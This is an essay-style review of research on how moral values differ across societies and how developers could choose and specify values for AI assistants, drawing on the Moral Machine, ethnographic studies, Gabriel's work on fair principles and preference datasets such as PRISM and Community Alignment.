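The researchers standardized the scores before grouping the countries, so the clusters show how countries compare with each other. A country with a below-average preference for sparing the young may still favor the young over the old. Similarly, players in nearly all countries tended to spare women, but the tendency was stronger in some countries than in others.

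Players' choices also varied with their country's culture, institutions and economy. Players from individualistic countries put more weight on saving the greater number, and players from collectivistic ones put less weight on saving the young, perhaps because their cultures stress respect for older people. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Players from countries with more unequal incomes distinguished more sharply between high- and low-status characters. The more a country differed from the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices differed from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49.

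These correlations make it less likely that the clusters are an accident of who found the website. But the players were self-selected and don't represent their countries. They also knew for certain who would die, which no real driver does. And because every option killed someone, their choices could show only how they rank the things they care about, so a player who sacrifices an old man to save a child may still place a high value on respect for the old.

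The results also don't settle what a car should do. In 2017 a German government commission proposed rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction by age, which clashes with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues don't think the commission has to follow public opinion, but they do think that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

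### The same order in 42 countries

The website also had a mode with three versions of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save five. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one worker. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the answers of 70,000 people in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020).

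In all 42 countries, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. The country averages were 81%, 72% and 51%. The researchers conclude that this order probably reflects basic features of human thinking rather than cultural norms. People find it worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and worse still to use physical force against them.

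The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries, especially in Footbridge. Americans accepted sacrifices much more often than people in China or Japan. But the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones, so earlier studies that compared only these countries may have exaggerated the gap between East and West. Asian countries also differed widely from each other.

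Acceptance was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily leave old friends and find new ones. Across the 23 countries with a measure of relational mobility, the correlations for the three dilemmas were between 0.56 and 0.67. Earlier experiments had shown that people have less trust in someone who endorses such a sacrifice. The researchers suggest that this loss of trust does more harm where lost friends are hard to replace. If that's right, countries differ partly because the way friendships work there affects what people can safely say, or even think, about sacrifice.

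The sample is a reason for caution about the agreement too. Of the about 20,000 players who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% were college-educated. Young graduates who enjoy online moral puzzles may be more alike across countries than other people are. But an earlier survey with large random samples in the United States, China and Russia also found that people accept the sacrifice more readily in Switch than in Loop, so the shared order is unlikely to be only an artifact of the website.

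The Footbridge average of 51% also shows disagreement within countries. People in a typical country were split almost evenly, so a developer who wanted an assistant to give such a country's view would not find a single answer to use.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Online experiments exclude people without internet access, and most questionnaires don't cover small societies. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) instead uses ethnographies, the detailed accounts that anthropologists write after living with a community. Its sample of 60 societies from around the world comes from an archive. The archive has at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year.

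The researchers were testing a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that seven kinds of behaviour will count as morally good everywhere: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. Two of them read 3,460 paragraphs on ethical matters and marked where the text presented one of these behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then checked the relevant paragraphs.

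Out of 962 moral judgments, 961 were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk value respect for property, so they seem to have held that value but admired daring more in this case.

The researchers found respect for property in 90% of the societies, helping family in 78%, helping the group in 73%, reciprocity in 72%, respect for superiors in 58%, bravery in 53% and fair division in 15%. A society where they didn't find a value may still have held it, because ethnographers had not set out to record these values, and the researchers found more of the seven in societies with more material. Fair division was also hard to code, because they counted it only where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and coders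 agreed poorly on it in the first round.

This is good evidence against the claim that moral values differ without limit. Earlier surveys provide similar evidence. In one that Curry and colleagues cite, people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia largely agreed on how much punishment various offences deserved. But Curry and colleagues' own test was fairly easy to pass. Its coding rules counted even a passing mention of "family loyalty" as a positive judgment, and it's hard to imagine a lasting community that thought it generally wrong to help one's family.

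The theory also leaves out some of what people moralize. The psychologist Paul Bloom points out in a published comment that people everywhere moralize sex and the treatment of the dead, which have little to do with cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* adds that the theory omits disgust, which moral foundations theory covers under purity. Societies might therefore agree on the seven values and still differ in what else they count as moral.

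### Values held, values ranked and conduct required

The evidence mostly suggests that people in different societies hold the same values. The ethnographies describe no society that thinks it bad to respect one's elders, and Schwartz's ten values are recognizable in very different countries. Societies are more likely to really differ over purity and religious duty, which some people consider central to morality and others hardly see as moral matters.

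Societies differ much more in how they rank values than in which values they hold. The Moral Machine measured how people trade some concerns against others, and the weights differed systematically between countries. The ethnographies are weaker evidence of this, because Curry and colleagues could code only whether a value was present, not how it ranked. Their impression was that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others, and that revenge was an overwhelming duty in some places, while keeping the peace within the group took precedence elsewhere. They also found 18 passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, nine of them between family and the group.

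Societies may also agree on a value and its rank but differ in the conduct they require. Nearly all the societies in the ethnographic sample respected property, but they varied considerably in who could own things (men, women, children or chiefs) and what they could own, which in some societies included other people. A finding that 90% of societies share this value is correct but would be nearly useless to someone drafting a property law. Value surveys tend to miss such differences because a respondent rates "respect for property" without saying whose property or which things.

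### From a value to a design requirement

Developers face the same problem when they turn a value into instructions. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a tool for this called the value hierarchy, which Van de Poel first proposed in 2013. Values are at the top, norms are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. Norms express what it means to respect or pursue a value in a given setting, and design requirements are specific enough to build and check.

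The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports a lecture example about housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that each hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, which is less than a sheet of A4 paper, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

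Going up the hierarchy means asking what each item is for. The floor area is there to give hens living space, and the living space is there for their welfare. Going down is harder because someone has to judge how much space is enough, using evidence about hens and, in practice, about costs. The answer can't be deduced from the principle that hens should have enough space, so a farmer and a vet can both accept that principle and disagree about 450 square centimetres without either contradicting themselves. A member of the audience asked whether a person who cared about animal welfare would design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed the question was important but said his method did not cover it.

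Some ways of taking these steps are still better than others. Meeting a norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A requirement should make clear where the norm applies, what it aims to achieve and what someone has to do. These tests rule out some proposals, such as painting the cages a cheerful colour, but several usually pass.

Before they write any norms, designers also need a conception of the value, meaning an account of what it consists in. In one of Van de Poel's examples, designers are building a health app that should protect privacy. They could truthfully say they had designed for privacy under any of three conceptions, but each would lead to a different app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control over one's own information, the app needs a screen where users can choose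 who sees what and change those choices later. If it means that information should flow only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers must first find out what people find appropriate.

The hierarchy can also help to locate a disagreement. People may disagree about whether a value is relevant to the design, how important it is, how best to conceive of it, or how to specify it. If they draw up their hierarchies separately and compare them, they can see which of these they disagree about.

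### Whether to move a parent into a care home

Suppose a man of 50 writes to an assistant about his mother. She is 82 and widowed, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. She wants to stay in her house, and he asks whether he should move her into a care home. The assistant serves two invented societies, A and B. People in both say they value autonomy, care for parents, safety and fairness. This would not surprise Curry and colleagues, whose coding rules list looking after a frail relative as one way of helping family.

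| Step | Society A | Society B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values | Autonomy, care for parents, safety, fairness | The same |
| What autonomy means | A person runs her own life | A family runs its own affairs, without outsiders deciding for it |
| Norm | Nobody may move a parent against her will if she understands the choice | The family decides together, and a child who can take a parent in must offer to |
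| Requirement for the assistant | Find out what the mother wants first, then compare help at home with a care home | Find out which relatives could take her in, and suggest a family meeting before comparing care homes |

The two specifications first differ just below the list of values, where someone has to define autonomy. Each society's norm is a reasonable response to its own conception of autonomy, and each requirement is a reasonable response to its norm. Many people in B would find an assistant built for A cold, because it treats a family matter as a choice between services. People in A might find an assistant built for B disrespectful to the mother, because it arranges a meeting about her life before asking what she wants.

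More detailed guidance on autonomy would not necessarily prevent this. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, written for a European project on digital farming, derives three requirements from autonomy: a system should always reveal the options, give information about them and show their pros and cons. An assistant could meet these requirements in both societies, but the developer would still have to decide whether moving in with the son is one option among several or the one to consider first, and whether his career counts as a reason against it. The requirements also don't settle whether the assistant should address the son, his mother or the whole family as the one who decides.

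Even if both societies came to share A's idea of autonomy, they might rank it differently against safety. The hierarchy helps less here, because it shows what each value requires but not which requirement takes priority when two conflict. One solution is to set a minimum for each value and accept any answer that meets them all. People in A might accept a considerable risk of another fall so that the mother can stay where she is, while people in B might want someone to be with her at night whatever she says. The two societies would have the same values and norms but set different minimums for safety.

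Fairness is also ambiguous. Suppose the man's sister has visited their mother every day for six years while he and his brother lived elsewhere, and he asks how the three of them should split the cost of the home. If fairness means equality, each pays a third. If it means proportionality, the sister's years of work count as a contribution and the brothers pay more. Both are ordinary meanings of fairness, which is why Atari and colleagues separated them. A developer who only instructs the assistant to "be fair" hasn't settled how much the sister should pay.

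Sometimes the advice should differ between societies even though their values are the same. If care homes in society A are well staffed and regularly inspected, while society B has only a few expensive ones with a bad reputation, then the norm "make sure that a frail parent is safe and well looked after" supports a care home in A and a relative's house in B. Someone who compared only the assistant's answers might mistake this for a difference in values. If B later built good homes, the advice there should change, but a model that had learned "people in B keep their parents at home" as a cultural fact would keep giving the old advice.

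People can also agree on a requirement without agreeing on the reasons for it, which Van de Poel calls an "overlapping consensus," a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. Households in A and B could both want the assistant to ask whether a doctor has looked into the falls, in A because the mother needs the facts to make her choice, and in B because her children owe her proper care. A requirement like this is more useful to a developer than a shared list of values because it can go into both versions unchanged.

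The norms in the table describe majorities, and the man's family may be in the minority, so the assistant could ask him who in his family usually makes such decisions.

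## Deciding whose values a system should follow

Suppose the company behind the care-home assistant can build one working version for society A and another for society B. It still has to decide whether each society should get its own version, and someone must have the authority to make that decision. The man asking about his mother may live in B but prefer A's version. His mother doesn't use the assistant, yet she has the most to lose from its advice.

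The choice of training method can favour some moral outlooks before anyone has discussed them, so engineers may not be able to put off deciding whose values a system should follow, as some hope to. Gabriel doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that researchers can first solve the technical problem and later load whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, which suits moral theories based on maximising something, such as happiness. But a right rules out certain acts however much other people would gain from them, and it may be hard to guarantee that a maximising system will respect that right.

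Even if a system learns values from people's behaviour, someone still has to choose which people it learns from and decide whether to leave out those who behave cruelly.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel argues against building the correct moral theory into AI systems, even if someone found it. Following John Rawls, he observes that reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, and that evidence and argument won't bring them all to agree. A company that built in the true theory would be imposing it on everyone it had failed to convince. With a powerful technology, this could become a form of domination.

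He therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality. They would have to agree only on how AI should behave, not on religion or the good life. His argument assumes that people are free and equal, a moral claim that a believer in natural hierarchy would reject, so the proposal isn't neutral between all values. It is hard to see how any proposal could be, because someone who thinks that certain people's views don't count has no reason to look for terms those people can accept.

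The choice of whose values an AI follows matters more as the AI controls more. A police department can enforce traffic laws but can't direct how every car moves, whereas AI practically could. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that such control could be a great benefit, provided everyone it affects has good reason to accept its outputs. Otherwise, AI may become an authoritarian force that locks unacceptable values into institutions.

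Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles: looking for principles people already share, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and combining their views by a formula or a vote.

### Principles people already share

People with different beliefs could reach an overlapping consensus on human rights, in which they support the same rights for different reasons. One person might support them because she thinks life is sacred, another because he thinks states owe them to citizens, and a third because they have a good record of preventing harm. Gabriel cites scholars who find justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

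He first considers a local version of this approach, in which each system follows the principles of justice that its own society endorses. In the United States, for instance, critics have judged parole algorithms by American ideas of fairness. But a practice can be oppressive even if most people in a society support it, and societies with decent but different principles can still conflict. Advanced AI may also prove as hard to divide along national lines as the internet has been. For these reasons he thinks AI also needs principles with global support, and human rights are his main candidate.

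Where cultures disagree deeply, human rights mostly set outer limits. In the care-home case, they rule out physical force against the mother, and perhaps leaving her without care. They don't determine whether a family meeting should come before her own wishes, so A and B could both keep their versions. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) describes a similar pattern in disputes between governments, where states accused of arbitrary killing or slavery seldom defend these practices as part of their culture. Cultural arguments play a larger part in disputes over more contested rights, and even those disputes are often about priorities.

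The main objection is that people may agree only on the words. Gabriel cites Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially over what these principles mean and how to apply them. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2025) notes that people have appealed to dignity, for example, to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* adds that the concept has roots in Western philosophy and Christianity, and that cultures interpret it differently.

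More specific rights would give more guidance, but fewer people would support them. Most people accept a right not to suffer violence, but it gives an assistant little help in deciding what to recommend. A right to good care in old age would help more, but fewer people accept that anyone has a duty to provide that care. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe individuals, so someone would have to work out what they require of a chat assistant.

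### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their place in society or their own moral beliefs, so they can't choose principles that favour themselves. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and suggests, more tentatively, that they would want it to leave room for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of this principle, AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

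Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who didn't know their position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that prioritise the worst-off, and to endorse them on reflection. The difference came from thinking more about fairness. Neither political orientation nor attitudes to risk explained it.

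In the care-home case, a person behind the veil wouldn't know whether she would be the mother, the son or the sister who visits every day, or whether she would live in A or B. She might choose a principle that protects whoever would suffer most from bad advice, probably the mother, and let each society decide the rest. This is a promising way to handle conflicts between positions. It's less clear that it can handle conflicts between moral outlooks, because an experimenter who hides people's positions from them still can't make them forget their upbringing.

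Critics can also object that the veil already favours one outlook. Behind it, people choose as individuals, without knowing their family ties or religion. Someone who thinks her duties come from being a particular person's daughter may reply that the veil hides what she needs to know. Rawls was fairly cautious about how far his theory applied. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, he meant it as the moral basis for a democratic society, and Gabriel notes that Rawls's tradition accepts that non-liberal societies might endorse different principles of justice.

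### Adding up views and voting on them

Social choice theory studies how to turn many individual judgments into a collective one. It doesn't require people to agree on anything beforehand, which makes it attractive where cultures differ. But combining rankings can go wrong even with three options. Suppose three equally large groups rank what should happen to the mother:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
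| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Help at home | Son's house | Care home |
| 2 | Son's house | Care home | Help at home |
| 3 | Care home | Help at home | Son's house |

Two of the three groups prefer help at home to the son's house, two prefer the son's house to the care home, and two prefer the care home to help at home. Whatever the assistant recommends, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking can satisfy all of a short list of mild conditions.

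Gabriel sees other difficulties with having a system add up preferences continuously. People's preferences are often inconsistent and change with the wording of the question, and a total says nothing about how benefits are spread. He is more hopeful about a democratic version, in which people discuss and vote on general principles and leave the details to others. Voting can give principles legitimacy, because people have then actually endorsed them. (Companies and governments have since run public exercises of roughly this kind.)

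A vote settles a deep disagreement by making one side lose, and the result depends on who votes. If everyone in the world has one vote, the rules for families in one country depend on how many people live elsewhere. If each state has one vote, governments speak for citizens who may never have chosen them. A vote can't establish who was entitled to take part in it, so that needs a separate argument.

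### The people a system affects

Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), develop the idea of fairness further. They reject two common accounts of alignment, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither account gives enough guidance to systems that work in many domains and deal with several parties, and that both neglect the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it influences.

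The mother's case shows why this matters. Even if an assistant carried out her son's intentions perfectly, she could still ask why it helped plan her move without ever considering her side. Telling her that it helped her son wouldn't give her a reason to accept the result.

Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with the principles that result from fair processes, and they expect these principles to vary with context. A and B could then have different versions, as long as people like the mother had a fair say in setting the principles for each. But societies may also disagree about what a fair process is. If people in B think that the eldest members should speak for a family, giving every adult an equal vote already overrides one of their norms.

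### From "societies differ" to "follow your society"

Some researchers think a system should take on the values of the society around it. *Culturally-attuned AI* proposes that AI agents learn values from the culture they operate in, because what is acceptable in one culture may not be in another. *Value systems of artificial intelligence and university students* calls for "cultural filters", especially in strongly religious societies, so that counselling or legal guidance doesn't conflict with users' priorities.

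The argument that AI systems should defer to each society's values because societies differ needs more support than it usually gets. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies hold different moral views. The surveys and experiments support a limited form of it, in which societies share many values but rank and apply them differently. Metaethical relativism is the much stronger claim that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a society's standards. It doesn't follow from descriptive relativism, because people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, as they did for centuries about what causes diseases.

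Even if metaethical relativism were true, it wouldn't follow that a company should give each society its own version of an AI system. The principle that outsiders should respect each society's values would itself be true only relative to societies that accept it. If a company's own society valued spreading its way of life, the company would do nothing wrong by that society's standards in exporting its values to everyone. Metaethical relativism also implies that a woman campaigning against a custom her society approves of is mistaken by definition, at least until she persuades enough people.

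One can also want different advice in different places without being a relativist. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* discusses the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who thinks we should not judge remote people by the standards of other societies. He distinguishes this view from indifferent relativism because he thinks values depend on the situation in which people hold them. Someone who believes in universal principles can accept part of this, since the same values can support different advice in places where care homes are worse.

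A better case for following local norms is that people have a claim to live under rules they endorse, and they usually know more about their circumstances than a distant company does. Breaking a norm can also offend people who expect others to follow it, whether or not the custom is justified. These arguments are strong for forms of address but much weaker for a custom that places a heavy burden on someone who had no say in it. They seem to justify a presumption in favour of local norms, which a critic can overturn by showing who bears the burden.

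### Who speaks for a society

A system designed to follow a society's values will often follow those of its majority or of the people who speak for it. The legal scholar Cao argues that human rights law should not make exceptions for cultural practices that violate those rights. She writes that such exceptions especially harm women, because people appeal to tradition or culture to defend many practices that deny women freedom and equality. If an assistant tells a daughter to get her father's permission before travelling because that is the norm where she lives, it enforces the norm on the person whose freedom the norm restricts.

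Matching the community's distribution of views doesn't solve her problem, because chance would then decide whether she got the majority's answer or the minority's. She needs to be able to hear the dissenting view and the reasons for it, and to know what she might lose by acting on it.

Governments often claim to speak for their country's culture. Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Such claims are also part of international rivalry. Coeckelbergh describes how the United States and the European Union invoke human rights in their competition with China, while China stresses social stability and rejects Western approaches. An elected government has a better claim than a dictatorship, but being elected to pass laws doesn't entitle it to decide how mothers and sons should talk to each other.

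Many people also belong to more than one culture. Carnegie Council's *Does Culture Matter* (1998) points out that people with roots in a local community may also share a business or technology culture with people on other continents. For example, a nurse who grew up in Lagos, works in Rotterdam and attends a Pentecostal church might ask an assistant how much money she ought to give a cousin who has lost his job. Her family, her colleagues and her congregation may give three different answers, and the assistant can't tell from her nationality which one matters most to her.

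The assistant can ask her which culture's norms to apply, and that works well as long as the consequences fall mainly on her. It works badly in the care-home case, because the son could choose the norms that give his mother less say.

### Western readings of universal principles

The case for universal principles looks weaker to people who had little part in writing them. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses the term coloniality for patterns of power that have survived the end of colonial rule. It distinguishes metropoles, such as rich states and large technology companies, which can set standards for others, from peripheries, which have less power to contest those standards. On this view, ethics described as "universal" is often the dominant group's ethics applied to everyone.

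India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit, reportedly because they didn't see their interests represented in it. The AI ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed show a similar imbalance. Private companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

*Whose responsibility?*, a review of African work on responsible AI, reports that many scholars find African values missing from global frameworks. These values include Ubuntu, which stresses humanity and interconnectedness; Ujamaa, an ideal of cooperative economics; and Umunna, which centres on family and social systems. The scholars argue that global frameworks present fairness, transparency and privacy as universal but define them in terms of Western liberal individualism.

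Ubuntu is based on the idea that a person is a person through other persons. Gabriel's reasonable candidates for alignment include an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds, which he compares to Ubuntu. An assistant built on Ubuntu might begin by asking about the mother's relationships and how the move would affect them, whereas society A's assistant begins with her individual choice. The Ubuntu assistant wouldn't have to side with the family against her, since a decision that humiliated her would damage the bonds the assistant is supposed to protect.

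A principle's origin doesn't show that it is wrong for other people, and people in several traditions have found their own reasons to support human rights. The decolonial argument is stronger against particular readings of a principle, such as one that treats privacy purely as an individual's control over data. Some of its best examples even depend on a common standard. Mohamed and colleagues use the term "ethics dumping" for the British firm Cambridge Analytica's testing of its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria, partly because data protection laws were weaker there. The complaint is that Kenyans and Nigerians got less protection than Britons, and a rule that each system should follow local standards would have made the testing easier to defend.

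They also warn against reducing the world to "the West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed. A periphery can lie within a single country. In New Zealand, the government initially targeted Māori with predictive algorithms for child welfare, even though Māori had long experienced institutional racism. Nobody could have learned what Māori families thought by appealing to New Zealand's national values.

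Mohamed and colleagues propose reverse tutelage, in which the centre learns from the periphery. In one case, people affected by a program that scored comments for toxicity exposed its limitations, and later releases improved. Coeckelbergh describes a related approach in the work of Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, who want cultures to find common ground through dialogue instead of fixing it in advance. Capurro reasons that no culture is complete, so each has something to learn.

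Coeckelbergh doubts that such dialogue can succeed amid nationalism and war. As a fallback, he suggests a bargain on minimal rules, which states would accept because the alternative is worse for all of them. That might prevent some disasters, but bargains usually favor the more powerful parties, which is what the decolonial critics objected to.

### Culture as an excuse and as a script

People who want to avoid ethical demands can appeal to culture. Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) describes two ways of doing this. They can say that the local culture lacks a value, for instance that people there don't care about privacy, or that it holds a conflicting value, for instance that it approves of state intervention. A company selling surveillance software could use either argument without asking any of the people who will be filmed.

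Wong thinks that advocates of human rights in AI have neglected culture, and that their approach needs to consider cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons. One way to tell a genuine appeal to culture from an excuse is to look at who makes it and who it could harm. A surveillance company that says a country doesn't value privacy has something to gain, so its claim deserves less trust than the same claim from the people under surveillance.

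Well-meaning developers can also make the mistake of treating culture as an objective thing that explains what people do. *Avoiding Culturalism in Technological Development* (Murphy and Largacha-Martínez, 2023) criticises algorithms that do this. They treat culture as "prepackaged", although people continually make it by talking and dealing with each other. A developer who stores "families in B decide together" as a fact about B has recorded one moment in that process, and probably one side's account of it.

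*Culturally-attuned AI* partly avoids this problem because it treats culture as changing and proposes that systems adapt to it. But a system that keeps learning from behaviour will pick up changes people had to accept as well as changes they wanted. It can also influence the behaviour it learns from. If people in B are arguing about whether daughters should give up work to look after their parents, an assistant that presents the old rule as "what people here do" supports one side, possibly in thousands of households at once.

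## Turning people's judgments into a training target

Suppose the company behind the care-home assistant decides that people in both A and B should help shape it. Preference tuning needs many judgments of individual answers, so the company has to recruit raters, choose which answers to show them, decide what to ask, and combine their replies. Each step can change what the assistant learns, even if every rater answers honestly.

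Three public datasets show how this works in practice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) recorded what 1,500 people thought of answers from 21 language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons between answers. Yao and colleagues later built Re3Culture, which addresses whose values a cultural target should represent, in which situations to observe them, and what kind of evidence reveals them.

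| Dataset | Raters | What they saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | English speakers born in 75 countries | Up to four models' answers to a prompt they wrote themselves | Rated each answer with a slider and commented on the conversation |
| Community Alignment | People in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Answers that a model had written to reflect diverse values | Chose between them, and explained 44% of their choices |
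| Re3Culture | People in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore | A question without any answers | Ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer |

### Who the raters are

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Outside Britain and the United States, they set similar quotas for each world region, because most of the site's workers in the remaining countries live in Europe or North America. The sample still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone in it wrote English. In many countries, people who do paid online studies in English are probably not typical of the population.

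Where participants came from affected which models ranked highest. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, while a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so a single shift like this may be partly due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 from their American and British samples, used each group's ratings to pick a model, and measured how well it suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. All-male groups tended to make worse choices for everyone else.

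In the American sample, groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the population, on average, at least as well as the models that representative groups chose. But the white groups' choices suited non-white people worse, which the average doesn't show. No model satisfied most people. Americans preferred the most popular one at most 45% of the time when it competed with three others picked at random.

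For Re3Culture, Yao and colleagues looked for people with lasting ties to one of the four communities, judging by their nationality, residence, language, family background and own sense of identity. They also wanted a mix of ages and genders, with people from different regions of the three larger countries and different ethnic groups in Singapore. Prolific had only a few dozen workers in China and in Singapore, so local firms did the recruiting.

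Participants filled in Schwartz's value questionnaire, scored from 0 to 5. Demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 points, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A company that recruited only young people in one country could therefore get a misleading picture of that country, even if every rater was really from there.

The two figures are close partly because the study covers China, Japan and South Korea, which share Confucian influences. Adding Brazil or Sweden would probably widen the gap between cultures. Averages for small groups also vary more by chance, which inflates the gap between those groups. Chance is unlikely to explain all of that gap, because random subsets of a community resembled the whole community more closely than its demographic groups did.

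The number of participants is also unclear. The abstract reports more than 700, while an appendix counts 924 who filled in the questionnaires. The appendix also reports 6,402 answers to concrete questions, an average of 12.7 per person, which implies that only about 504 people answered them. The same calculation gives roughly 100 people each in Japan and South Korea. These samples are large enough to compare countries, but small for comparing older and younger women within one country.

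### What the raters see

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model generates four secular replies, a religious rater picks the best of them, and the dataset records a preference for a secular reply.

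To find out how common this is, they surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. Most of the prompts concerned one of Inglehart and Welzel's two axes, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression. Two answers took opposite ends of the axis, one was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned toward each combination of values.

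The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models, so the models' answers matched the preferences of fewer than half. This figure is fairly rough, partly because only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two axes. Each person's score on an axis was therefore based on about seven choices, so some of the differences between people must be chance. The models' scores are also inexact because a language model judged which values their answers expressed, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

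Similar answers make poor training data. When a model generated four answers by random sampling, the usual method, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. More randomness didn't reliably help, because different wording can express the same values. Asking a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%, although the request didn't mention tradition or survival.

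Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn people's preferences for each end of the two axes from each kind of data, using four common methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 different models, but much better with the deliberately varied answers. Recruiting more religious raters would not have solved the problem in PRISM, because they would have had the same answers to choose from.

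Community Alignment therefore uses deliberately varied answers. This is a clear improvement, but it relies on a model to make the answers diverse. In the care-home case, a model might generate four answers about how to find out what the mother wants, and none suggesting that her son should take her in. If many people in B want that suggestion, their ratings can't show it.

Re3Culture avoids this problem by having participants write their own answers, but someone still has to choose the questions. Yao and colleagues collected candidates from conversations with chatbots and from earlier datasets, including PRISM. A language model removed questions that facts alone could settle and searched the web for signs that people face the situation. Several models then answered each question in the role of people from different cultures, and a question was kept only if their answers differed enough. Participants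 used a question only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for cultural importance, distinctiveness and realism.

The participants' choices varied somewhat by country. Singaporean participants chose questions about religion about two percentage points more often than the average for the four communities, and questions about family were slightly more popular in China. But participants could choose only from the questions that passed the filters. If the models hadn't learned that people in Japan and South Korea disagree about something, the filters probably removed the question before anyone in either country saw it. The filters also favour questions on which cultures seem to differ, so the dataset can't show how often cultures differ in ordinary life.

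### What the raters are asked

A rater in B may believe that a young woman should take a job abroad while knowing that most of her neighbours would disagree. If the company only asks her which of two answers is better, she has to guess whether it wants her own view or theirs. Yao and colleagues had participants fill in the questionnaires and answer the concrete questions once with their own views and once with what they thought their community expects.

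The two sets of values were similar but not the same. Personal answers are better evidence of what people in a community value. Perceived expectations are more useful for questions about etiquette, such as how to address a future mother-in-law. But people may overestimate support for highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes, or fail to notice that their neighbours have changed their minds.

The study's quality checks may have exaggerated this difference in the written answers. Reviewers queried participants whose personal and community answers were very similar in at least 60% of cases, and required changes when the figure exceeded 80%. Someone who shared her community's values would have looked careless. Reviewers also sent back answers about the community that reflected only a very small minority's view. These rules make sense as protection against copied or careless work, but they also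 remove some real agreement and dissent.

Value questionnaires would be cheaper for the company than concrete questions, and they already cover many countries. But Yao and colleagues found that a person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would put first in a particular case only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

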